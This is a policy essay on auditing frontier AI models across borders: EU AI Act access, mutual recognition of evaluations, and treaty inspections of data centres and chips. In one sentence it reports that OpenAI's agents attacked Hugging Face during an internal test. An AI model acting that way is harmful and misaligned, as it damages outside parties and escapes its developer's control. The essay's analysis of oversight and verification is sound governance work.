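The American ban explains at most 18 of the 101 days, though it may have complicated the talks afterwards. ENISA may have started testing some days before Regnier announced it, so the actual wait could have been a little shorter. The Commission had 39 days in which it could have begun the Article 92 procedure, and there is no public sign that it did.

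OpenAI moved much faster than Anthropic. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The same law applied to both companies that month, so the law cannot explain the difference. OpenAI had offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May without being asked, nearly three months before the EU could have compelled it to. Anthropic had never released its model to the general public, and its home government had already restricted it once. With only two cases, it is hard to know how much each of these factors mattered.

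ENISA probably got access to Mythos by agreement. Regnier attributed the access to "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The Next Web presents the testing as an early example of the AI Act at work and says Article 55 gives regulators the right to examine models, but that article sets out duties for developers. The power to demand access is in Article 92, which assigns evaluations to the AI Office and to experts appointed by the Commission, whereas ENISA is a cybersecurity agency. The approach of August may have made Anthropic more willing to grant access, but the Commission has not said whether it did.

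Neither side disclosed which configuration of Mythos ENISA received, so an outsider could not properly compare ENISA's findings with AISI's even if both published them. In November ENISA was still working out how AI should affect its assessment of the threat to Europe, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026).

### Where the law runs out

The June ban makes it hard to defend supporters' claim that a market regulator does not need a foreign government's consent. If the Commission had already had its powers and had demanded Mythos 5 on 15 June, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to comply. Without one, it would have had to break US law or face a European fine, and the fine would not have given the Commission access to the model.

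The AI Act does little about the data centre in a third country, whose operator may sell nothing in Europe. The Commission can order the developer to supply any chip-use records it holds or can obtain under its contract, but records that come through the developer are no longer an independent check on it. The July rules mention the infrastructure that hosts a model, which may be in a different country from the machines that trained it. Mondaq notes that the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain products built on a company's own model. European officials could not use that power in a third country without its government's permission.

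The Act may also limit when regulators can audit a model. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission could evaluate models before release. But a Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules would not apply during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies even then. If the official is right, European auditors could ask for records of a training run once the model was on sale, but would have no general right to watch the run as it happened.

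A developer can also keep a model off the market. At the hearing in May, Sioli described Anthropic's commitments as applying if and when it released Mythos to the general public. A company that uses a powerful model only to speed up its own research has no European customers for that model to lose. A model can do damage outside the company before anyone has bought it, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

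Open-weight models pose a different problem. After the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a model in January 2025, authorities in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations and Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but people could still download the weights. CEPS proposes putting duties on the sites that distribute such models. That might limit the models' spread, but it would not give auditors access to DeepSeek's offices or training records.

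The AI Office may also lack the staff to do this work. Of its 140 staff, 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web reports that the team that began enforcement had 36 people. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The Commission can hire outside experts, but Christoph warns that few are qualified. A team of 40 might manage one deep evaluation at a time, but the first requests went to more than 30 companies.

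Even a well-staffed office with full access could still depend on the developer's judgement about what counts as safe. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious, but another developer might count refusals as failures and report a less capable model. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where developers make such choices and require developers to explain each one. The Commission would not need anyone else's permission to do this, and auditors in other countries could use the answers.

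### How strong is the threat of losing Europe?

Supporters can reply that developers will cooperate because they need their European customers. The fines are also large enough to worry even the biggest companies. Christoph estimates that the maximum, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. Because the Commission calculates this limit from all of a company's sales, a developer cannot shrink it by selling less in Europe. American regulators relied on similar leverage in their dispute over Chinese audit papers, when they could threaten to remove Chinese companies from US stock exchanges.

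A regulator may not have to carry out the threat. Christoph points to the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues the platforms began to take compliance more seriously. AI developers might respond the same way to one well-chosen evaluation.

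The threat works best on a company that wants to sell something Europe could do without. In the case of Mythos, European banks and public agencies were asking for the model for their own defence, so a ban would have hurt them while Anthropic kept its American customers. The Commission could still have put pressure on the company through its other products if it had found a breach. But the US government increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade dispute, so a large fine on an American developer could lead to retaliation against European companies that have nothing to do with AI.

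Market access is therefore good leverage for getting documents and testing models already on sale. This leverage is weaker when the home government forbids disclosure or the developer has decided not to sell.

### What would make it reciprocal

The AI Act lets European officials examine American models, but it gives American officials no right to examine anything in Europe. The United States could pass a similar law, so that each side could inspect any developer that sold in its market. The arrangement would still be lopsided, because almost all the frontier developers on either side are American. Europe's best-known developer, the French company Mistral, is well behind them.

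Europe would have to offer Washington something else. EU countries that host American companies' data centres could promise American auditors entry to the buildings and help with the operators' records. The Commission could also promise to tell Washington first when its testers found a dangerous capability, which would partly address American worries about leaks. In return, the United States could give named European testers a standing export licence.

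Europe might also have to give up some of its new powers. Switching off a developer's logs protects a test, but if the weights later leaked, the American government would have no record of what the European testers did with them. Before insisting on such terms, the Commission could ask whether France would let American officials into Mistral with the same access as the company's employees and with the logs turned off.

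## The view that one country's review should count in another

The United States might not need to send auditors to Mistral if it were willing to rely on a European review of the company. Under this kind of mutual recognition, most auditors stay in their own countries and send only their findings abroad.

### Why governments would share reviews

Few people can test frontier models well. If London, Brussels, Ottawa and Tokyo each run the same hacking tests on the same model, four teams work on one question and have less time for tests that nobody has tried. Christoph warns in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026) that developers may also have to prepare a different package of evidence for each of five jurisdictions.

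Every extra team is also a security risk. METR has six people at Anthropic with close to an employee's access. If five governments each sent a team of that size, a spy would have 30 outsiders to bribe or hack, rather than the six there would be if one team shared its report. A home government that worries about leaks could do the sensitive work itself and send its allies the findings.

Many countries could not do their own reviews. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers in Beijing, assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker at technical evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions. A country that cannot do its own review may have to accept a foreign one or go without.

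### The steps from shared methods to full recognition

Governments can rely on each other a little or a lot. The table starts with the arrangement that needs the least trust.

| Step | What the second government does | AI cooperation by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share methods | Runs its own tests with the same tools and rules | The institutes' network has issued guidance |
| Share results | Reads the other's findings alongside its own | US-UK and UK-Canada partnerships provide for it |
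| Test jointly | Divides up the work on a common set of tests | Several exercises, mostly on public models |
| Accept results | Relies on the other's findings and skips its own test | No public agreement |
| Accept auditors | Relies on any auditor whom an agreed body has approved | No public agreement between countries |
| Accept a whole regime | Treats the other country's rules and enforcement as good enough | Proposals only |

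A government takes a much bigger step when it accepts another country's audit results than when it uses them to inform its own review. Once it accepts them, it no longer makes its own assessment, which its citizens may expect it to do.

The American and British institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024. They planned a common approach to testing, at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and possible staff exchanges, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. They later tested a model together before its release, as Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Looking Ahead*. But neither institute committed to skipping a test because the other had already run it.

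Britain and Canada renewed their own partnership on 13 October 2026. Its wording comes closer to recognition, since the two governments will work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake" of good security practices, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They will also share more information, with sensitive reports going through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The announcement does not oblige Canada to accept British test results.

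Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that Britain's AISI and the EU's AI Office could recognise each other's evaluation results and develop consistent ways to accredit the people who design tests. They would keep the work separate where a test needs sensitive information or deep access to a model, which would exclude much of what an auditor most wants to know. By March 2025 AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none, so at that point AISI would have had no AI Office results to recognise.

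The World Internet Conference recommends the same order as the table. It wants countries to exchange methods and test jointly first, and then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results".

### What the joint tests found

The institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

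In its second joint exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) tested whether a model behaves differently when asked the same question in another language. Members translated or checked questions from three existing test sets in ten languages, including Farsi, Korean, Kiswahili and Telugu. The questions covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. Singapore put them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and used another AI model to grade the answers. People at the member institutes who knew each language then checked the grades.

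Britain led a second part on hacking. It gave Mistral Large 40 tasks in English and Korean, with ten attempts at each, and also ran 13,000 prompts from a French test set ten times.

The automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages, with some exceptions in areas such as privacy. But the human reviewers disagreed with those grades in several languages, especially those in which models may have had less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A government that had accepted the automatic scores would have adopted the grader's mistakes without knowing it. The human reviewers also found room for interpretation, even with detailed guides and agreed criteria.

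In a pilot the previous November, members had not agreed on all their prompting methods in advance. This time they agreed on them for the hacking tests and used the same British software, Inspect, which made the results quicker to review.

The exercise had limits that matter for recognition. The reported results came from a single run in each language, and some languages had few human checkers. Anyone could download the models, so the institutes did not have to deal with an unreleased system or a developer that restricted access. The network also warned against treating the results as a judgement on whether any model was safe to release. A third exercise, published in July 2025, moved on to AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking.

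Christoph reports that by February 2026, members' workshops at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had shown growing consensus on what testers should disclose about their working conditions. Members had not settled how much report formats could vary, or how to assess a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it.

Members took up such questions after the network listed several in a post that month. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, Canada about what evaluators should share, and France about what to do first when resources are short. The network also completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose tests, make settings and scoring comparable, bring out a model's full ability, and keep records.

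In its answer, France advises testers to start with the decision that a test will inform. This makes recognition difficult when two authorities have different decisions to make. If Britain tests a model to warn its hospitals, even a good test may not help the Commission determine whether the developer broke the law.

### What a report must state to be useful abroad

Suppose a British report says that a model failed to break into a test network. A Japanese regulator can do little with that finding unless it knows which version of the model was tested, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the testers could see the model's internal workings or only its answers. It also needs to know how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities and how many attempts they made.

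Christoph wants every evaluation summary to state the model version, the testers' credentials and access, their methods for eliciting abilities, the statistics, the types of danger covered and the known limitations. For tests in which people attack a model's defences, he would add who the attackers were, how long they spent and what constraints they worked under. He proposes that regulators agree on these minimum contents without promising to accept each other's conclusions. A regulator in Canberra could then read a European report and decide whether it was good enough. This would need much less trust than full recognition and would still save work whenever the regulator accepted the report.

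The World Internet Conference distinguishes what a model can do from the risk that remains after the developer adds safeguards. Without this distinction, two countries could test the same model and correctly report opposite results.

Canada's institute argues for openness about the purpose and method of a test, but would hold back dangerous biological or hacking data and the details of successful jailbreaks. A foreign regulator may need those details to judge whether the testers did a good job. Britain can send them to Canada through the Five Eyes, but Japan, France and the Commission are outside that alliance and would probably have to accept such findings with less evidence or repeat the test.

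### How America and Europe came to accept each other's drug inspections

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They inspect factories for good manufacturing practice, which includes clean equipment, pure ingredients and reliable records. An American and a European inspector visiting the same factory would look for mostly the same things.

The United States and the EU first agreed to rely on each other's inspections in a deal that took effect on 1 December 1998. Under its *Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices Annex*, each side would give the other's inspection reports "normal endorsement" once both had established that their systems were equivalent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore had to assess the inspection systems of 15 countries. The FDA expected to need about $10 million for the transition and the first year, including the cost of about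 125 full-time staff, according to *Mutual Recognition Agreement*, a 1999 review by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The two sides never fully implemented the annex.

The United States and the European Union tried again in 2017 and changed what acceptance meant. Under USTR's *United States – European Union Amended Sectoral Annex*, accepting an inspection report means relying on its factual findings. If French inspectors write that a factory kept no cleaning records, the FDA takes that as true and decides for itself how to respond. The two sides' procedures do not have to be identical.

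The FDA still examined every national inspectorate. Abdoo (2019) recalls in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* that from 2014 FDA experts went to Europe to watch EU officials audit all 28 of them. The annex's 2017 text set seven criteria, including legal powers, control of conflicts of interest, sufficient resources and trained inspectors. Each inspectorate had to send an audit report, four inspection reports, its inspectors' training files and a list of its factories. The FDA then had 70 days from receiving the translation to decide. It recognised the last country, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019. The whole annex would have lapsed on 15 July if the FDA had not assessed every country that had submitted proper documentation.

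Each side kept several ways to check the other:

- It can ask for a document and expect it within 30 days.
- It can request a new inspection, and must get an answer within 15 days.
- It can reject a report that looks inconsistent or inadequate, if it gives reasons.
- It can suspend its recognition of an inspectorate.
- It can inspect a factory itself, although both sides treat this as an exception, and the local authority may come along.

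European inspectorates also undergo an audit every five or six years, which the FDA may observe.

The agreement has saved work. By December 2019 the FDA had put off 157 inspections in Europe after reading European reports, according to Abdoo, then an FDA official. The Europeans had done 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had done 14 at theirs. It is less clear whether medicines became safer. A committee of the US National Academies studied such agreements around the world and found surprisingly little data on how well they worked.

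The agreement also grew slowly. Veterinary medicines needed separate assessments, which the FDA finished only on 29 May 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). The agreement still excludes human vaccines, as well as investigational medicines (those still in trials), which are the nearest equivalent to an unreleased AI model.

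Since October 2025, an extension has let European regulators rely, case by case, on FDA inspections in third countries. A similar clause for AI could let Europe use an American inspection of a third-country data centre that European officials have no right to enter.

### Approving the auditors instead

Governments can also agree on which inspectors are qualified and let them inspect on behalf of all. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, an approved auditing organisation audits a manufacturer once against the requirements of every participating regulator. The pilot ran from 2014 to 2016, and the programme has been fully operational since January 2017, according to FDA's *Third Party Inspection Devices*. The final report on the pilot came out in June 2017, after the full programme had begun.

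Each regulator could use the audits differently. *FDA Audit Policy for Medical Devices* explains that Canada requires them for many devices, Brazil uses them when it issues certificates, and Japan may skip its own site visit. Australia uses them to avoid duplicate audits. The EU takes part only as an observer. The FDA accepts the reports in place of routine inspections but still sends its own staff when it suspects a problem, and FDA's *Use of MDSAP* confirms that all the agency's other types of inspection continue.

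AI regulators could copy this fairly easily. For example, several governments could approve METR or Apollo Research as auditors, and each could use their reports as its own law required. The governments would need common conditions for approval. The AI Evaluator Forum, a body for outside testers, has published a standard called AEF-1 on independence, depth of access and transparency. Christoph suggests building on it to create an accreditation process that a new evaluator could complete within six months.

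American states have begun to write their own rules on AI audits. Illinois now requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. California and New York only ask developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, and lawmakers in both states removed stronger requirements before the bills became law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California has since decided to create a register of AI auditors and to ban anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia is studying a licensing system, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

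A developer could commission one audit for Illinois and disclose it in California and New York. But an auditor who visits a San Francisco company on behalf of Illinois may also have to register in California, and perhaps one day in Virginia. Neither CSIS nor the Transparency Coalition mentions a duty for one state to accept another's audit or auditor. States could add such a duty more easily than countries could, since they share a language, a federal government and much of their commercial law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify* that California's law has already inspired those in New York and Illinois. The Trump administration prefers a single federal law that overrides the state laws, which would make recognition between states unnecessary.

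Recognition between an American state and the EU would be harder. The state laws focus on catastrophes, which they define by many deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which even an excellent Illinois audit might not cover.

### A limit on what members must accept

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A licensed laboratory tests the product and a national body issues a certificate. Five countries, including the United States and Britain, agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's certificates, and about 30 now take part. Some accept certificates but issue none, an arrangement that would suit a country with no AI testers.

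The standard has seven assurance levels, and testers examine a product's design and code more closely as the level rises. At first members recognised certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to level 2, but kept level 4 for products tested against a specification that members had developed together for that type of product. They wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce at a reasonable cost, which was harder without a common specification. A group of European countries went on recognising some higher levels among themselves.

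A member can also refuse to recognise a certificate if it will use the product to protect classified information. Governments therefore accept foreign tests of an office firewall but may insist on running their own if the firewall is for a defence ministry.

An AI agreement could work the same way, with allies accepting each other's audits at AAL-1 or AAL-2 and doing anything deeper themselves. That would save a lot of routine testing. But governments care about frontier models largely because of hacking and weapons, where they would be quickest to use a national-security exception. If they used it for every important model, the agreement would cover only tests of little concern to them.

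### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the fullest form of recognition, in which an International AI Organization would certify countries and leave the companies to national regulators. It would check whether a country had adopted the agreed minimum rules and could enforce them. Members would ban imports of products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips to those countries.

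Aviation already works roughly like this. A UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines. American inspectors do not have to check every foreign plane, because the US aviation regulator can keep out a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of the agency's standards.

The proposal would keep foreign inspectors out of AI laboratories most of the time, which should appeal to governments worried about secrets. Countries with few experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Trager and colleagues would also make the trade bans a condition of certification, so that countries would punish a rule-breaker by default and no government would have to volunteer.

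Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading AI countries would soon have national regulators who licensed developers or did something similar. The United States still has no such regulator, so an honest organisation could not have certified it in 2026. The organisation's members would then have had to ban products built on most of the world's best models, and few would have done so. Trager and colleagues also warn that the departure of a key country could set off a chain of exits. The plan makes more sense as an addition once Washington has a regulator than as a way to persuade it to create one.

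### When the first reviewer gets it wrong

If one institute misses a dangerous flaw, every country that relies on its review misses it too. TACD, an alliance of American and European consumer groups, raised a similar worry about the 1998 agreement. Its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) argued that looser oversight would make it easier for companies to evade the rules, and warned that tying two systems together could make both harder to improve.

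If any one review misses a given flaw one time in five, two independent reviews would both miss it only one time in 25, so cancelling the second makes a miss five times as likely. In practice the increase would be smaller, because institutes that use the same software and tests tend to miss the same things. Recognizing another country's review could even improve safety if the second institute spent the time it saved on a different test. The FDA had a similar aim when it planned to move inspectors from well-run European factories to riskier ones. An AI agreement could require institutes to redirect the saved time in this way, since a finance ministry might otherwise use the saving to justify a budget cut.

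Errors may also be deliberate. A government might be lenient with a national champion, or its testers might depend on the goodwill of the company they are testing. The drug agreement provides for checks on the inspectorates themselves, and Common Criteria members send experts to observe a new certification body before they accept its certificates. Such checks work well for stable institutions, but the American AI centre has changed so much since 2025 that an assessment from two years ago would be a poor guide to its current work, and audits every five or six years would be far too infrequent.

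Spot checks offer better protection. An ally could accept most American results and repeat a few that it chose without notice. It could also reopen a review when new evidence appeared, such as a jailbreak that the first testers had missed. Both require access to the model, and the American controls of June 2026 showed how fast a home government can take that away. The FDA can rely on French inspectors partly because it can still inspect French factories itself. Recognition therefore cannot fully replace reciprocal access, because allies need a right of entry even if they rarely use it.

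### Models change faster than factories

A drug factory may use the same equipment and procedures for years, so an inspection report stays useful much longer than a finding about an AI model, which can be out of date within weeks. Under the Common Criteria, a product's maker analyses each change to it. A small change needs only a short check, while a large one needs a new evaluation. This is manageable for a firewall, but AI developers often cannot tell in advance whether a change is small, because a little extra training can alter behaviour they did not mean to change.

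The drug and device precedents apply best to audits of how a company works. A review of how a developer protects its weights, handles incidents or decides on a release could stay useful for months, and allies could reasonably accept it for a fixed period. They should stop accepting a test score when the developer changes the weights, the safeguards or the tools the model can use. The developer would have to report such changes to every government relying on the result.

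Even this would not help when the last change comes just before launch, as it did with GPT-5.5.

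## The view that rival states need mutual inspections by treaty

Mutual recognition only works between governments that trust each other's testers. If a Chinese institute reported that a Chinese model was safe, officials in Washington would suspect the Communist Party of dictating the result, and Beijing would have similar doubts about an American report. Neither side could rely on market power instead. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so Beijing cannot threaten to shut them out, and an American sales ban would do little against the many open-weight Chinese models.

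Supporters of a treaty argue that even rivals have a reason to agree on AI safety rules, because a system that helped terrorists build a weapon, or escaped its developer's control, could hurt both countries. But a government that followed the rules alone could fall behind one that cheated, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Supporters therefore conclude that each side must be able to inspect the other to check that it is keeping its promises. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let inspectors into each other's missile bases, despite their deep distrust.

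### What inspectors would check

Suppose the United States and China agreed that developers must test every very large model for weapons risks before releasing it. Inspectors would first check what each government had declared: its data centres, the number of AI chips in each, the large training runs and the test results. Then they would look for anything left out, such as a secret training run in a declared data centre or a data centre missing from the list.

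Chips are the easiest item to check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think international inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres to count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

A chip count shows how much computing a site could do, but inspectors also need to know what it did, so the operator would keep a register of every job. A data centre running 50,000 chips for 30 days, for example, provides 1.5 million chip-days. If the operator can prove what the chips were doing for 1.45 million of them, inspectors have to work out whether a forbidden training run would fit into the remaining 50,000 chip-days. They could test the register by repeating some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak, though Scher and Thiergart call building one "a tall order".

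Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect cheating without the others. One uses security features inside the chips to record what they do. Another uses external taps to read the data passing between chips, and a third uses external sensors to measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, so a government that had fooled the sensors would still have to keep its engineers quiet.

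The layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Some of the equipment for those layers does not exist yet.

### Who would inspect, and on what grounds

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Its inspectors would visit only the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips for tampering with the remote monitoring. Members would refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that failed the agency's checks. Belfield's agency would inspect companies and their buildings directly, whereas the one Trager and colleagues proposed would certify governments.

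However, Belfield expects such an agency to consist of US allies and leave out China, because of the general hostility between the US and China, Chinese anger over American chip controls and Western fear of Chinese spies. So at first the agency would not inspect the country Washington distrusts most.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that would include China as a founding member. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers fear that AI much smarter than people would cause human extinction. Besides requiring inspections, the treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit that many existing models already exceed, and would restrict research into better training methods. Governments that reject the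 ban could still adopt its inspection rules.

Under those rules, a joint technical body would continuously monitor every data centre with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The body could use resident inspectors, cameras and power measurements. If it could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The United States and China would also run their own verification teams and receive everything the joint body collected.

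A government with credible information about a secret site could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then foreign officials could watch it and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both governments would approve the inspectors. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year.

This procedure has a serious weakness. An Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. The draft's inspection rules make no exception for a member accused of cheating, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. A veto would look suspicious, but it would still keep the inspectors out.

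| Proposal | Who inspects | What leads to a check | What could start soonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | International inspectors | A government declares its chips | Counting chips and installing cameras |
| Baker and colleagues | Governments, partly through devices that both sides have vetted | Someone uses thousands of AI chips for months | Whistleblower programmes and interviews |
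| Belfield | An international agency, probably without China | Random selection at the largest data centres | Joint work by allied institutes, with inspections much later |
| Scher and colleagues | A joint technical body, plus American and Chinese teams | Continuous monitoring of declared sites; credible information about others | Locating the largest data centres, within days or weeks |

### Finding a data centre that nobody declared

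Critics of the nuclear comparison say that AI is software, which is much easier to hide than a missile. Belfield replies that this is true of the finished model but not of its training, which takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity.

Scher and colleagues give rough estimates of how large a secret site could be before someone noticed. A data centre with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use. Intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. The researchers are unsure about 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

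Whether this is good enough depends on the size of training run the treaty covers. By their figures, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. The table extends that calculation to larger sites and to runs of 10^26 operations, assuming that large groups of chips work as efficiently as small ones. In 2024, Belfield described 10^26 operations as the emerging threshold for extra government scrutiny.

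| Hidden H100s | Chance of finding the site | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very good | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably good | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Becoming poor | 4 months | 32 years |

A treaty that only covered runs of 10^26 operations or more could still work if inspectors missed a site with 1,000 chips, since the site would need three years to complete a single run. The same site could reach the lower MIRI limit in 12 days. In the accounting example, if the chips were H100s, the 50,000 unexplained chip-days would be enough for four runs at the MIRI limit, but only about 4% of one run at 10^26 operations.

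Training runs are also getting easier to hide. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years. Spies could probably find the larger site but might miss the smaller one. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research, which is probably the hardest part of the treaty for a government to accept. A state could also hide a training run by dividing it among several small data centres.

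For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Belfield points out that controlled nuclear goods have between six and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. If sales records showed 60,000 chips going to a country whose data centres held 50,000, the missing 10,000 would be a good reason to request an inspection.

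Chip tracking would work less well in China, which is building its own supply chain, and inspectors would first have to find the chips that companies have already sold. Informers could help with these problems. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, few enough for foreign governments to interview many of them. They also propose offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, though this would still depend on someone being brave enough to come forward.

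None of this would do much to control a model once it existed. Scher and colleagues admit that detecting the training of a new model is much easier than making sure nobody uses an existing one dangerously.

### What arms control inspectors could do

The New START treaty of 2010 is the closest precedent for inspections between rivals. The United States and Russia could each make up to 18 visits a year, ten to bases with deployed nuclear weapons and eight to sites with only non-deployed ones. Because the visiting side chose the site at short notice, the host had to keep all its sites in order. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic halted visits in March 2020. Russia later refused to resume them and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

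Nuclear inspectors can move faster. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, they normally give 24 hours' notice before visiting a location, or two hours if they are already on the site for another inspection and want to see a different building. The agency makes such visits regularly. But the strictest rules apply to countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China accept IAEA inspections only at civilian facilities they have volunteered.

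A country that has agreed to inspections can still refuse them. In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected sites in North Korea, partly on the basis of intelligence from other governments. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The MIRI draft bases its challenge inspections on this rule but changes who can stop one. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, so the accused country cannot block it alone. That country gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site.

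The host may also protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons through managed access, which lets it cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. Chemical inspectors can work around this by taking samples, since traces of a chemical may survive a hurried clean-up. An AI inspector would learn much less from a data centre with its computers logged off, and an operator could delete the records of a training run long before the 108 hours were up. The 24-hour limit in the MIRI draft is an improvement, but an operator could probably still delete many files in that time.

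No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. Supporters can argue that the threat of one has deterred cheating. Governments may also have held back because they fear retaliation, or the embarrassment of accusing someone and finding nothing. When reports of chemical attacks came from Syria, the organisation that runs the Convention sent fact-finding missions instead.

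This record supports routine visits over challenge inspections. The United States and Russia inspected each other under New START for years because the treaty gave each a yearly quota of visits, which it could use without accusing the other of anything.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The Trump administration opposes international control of AI. At the UN in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". China is more open to an international organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed one for cooperation on AI in July 2025, but it would not necessarily have the power to inspect Chinese data centres.

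US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In September 2026 the two governments held another AI dialogue, the first within their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's Commerce Ministry. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue in November and that they would set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, and neither quoted passage mentions inspections.

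That same month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for global cooperation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He made it the last of three steps, after embedded evaluators and an agreement among developers to control the speed of progress. Anthropic could take the first step alone, but the third requires governments. After the summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

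Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even for the warning channel, both countries would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support. China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

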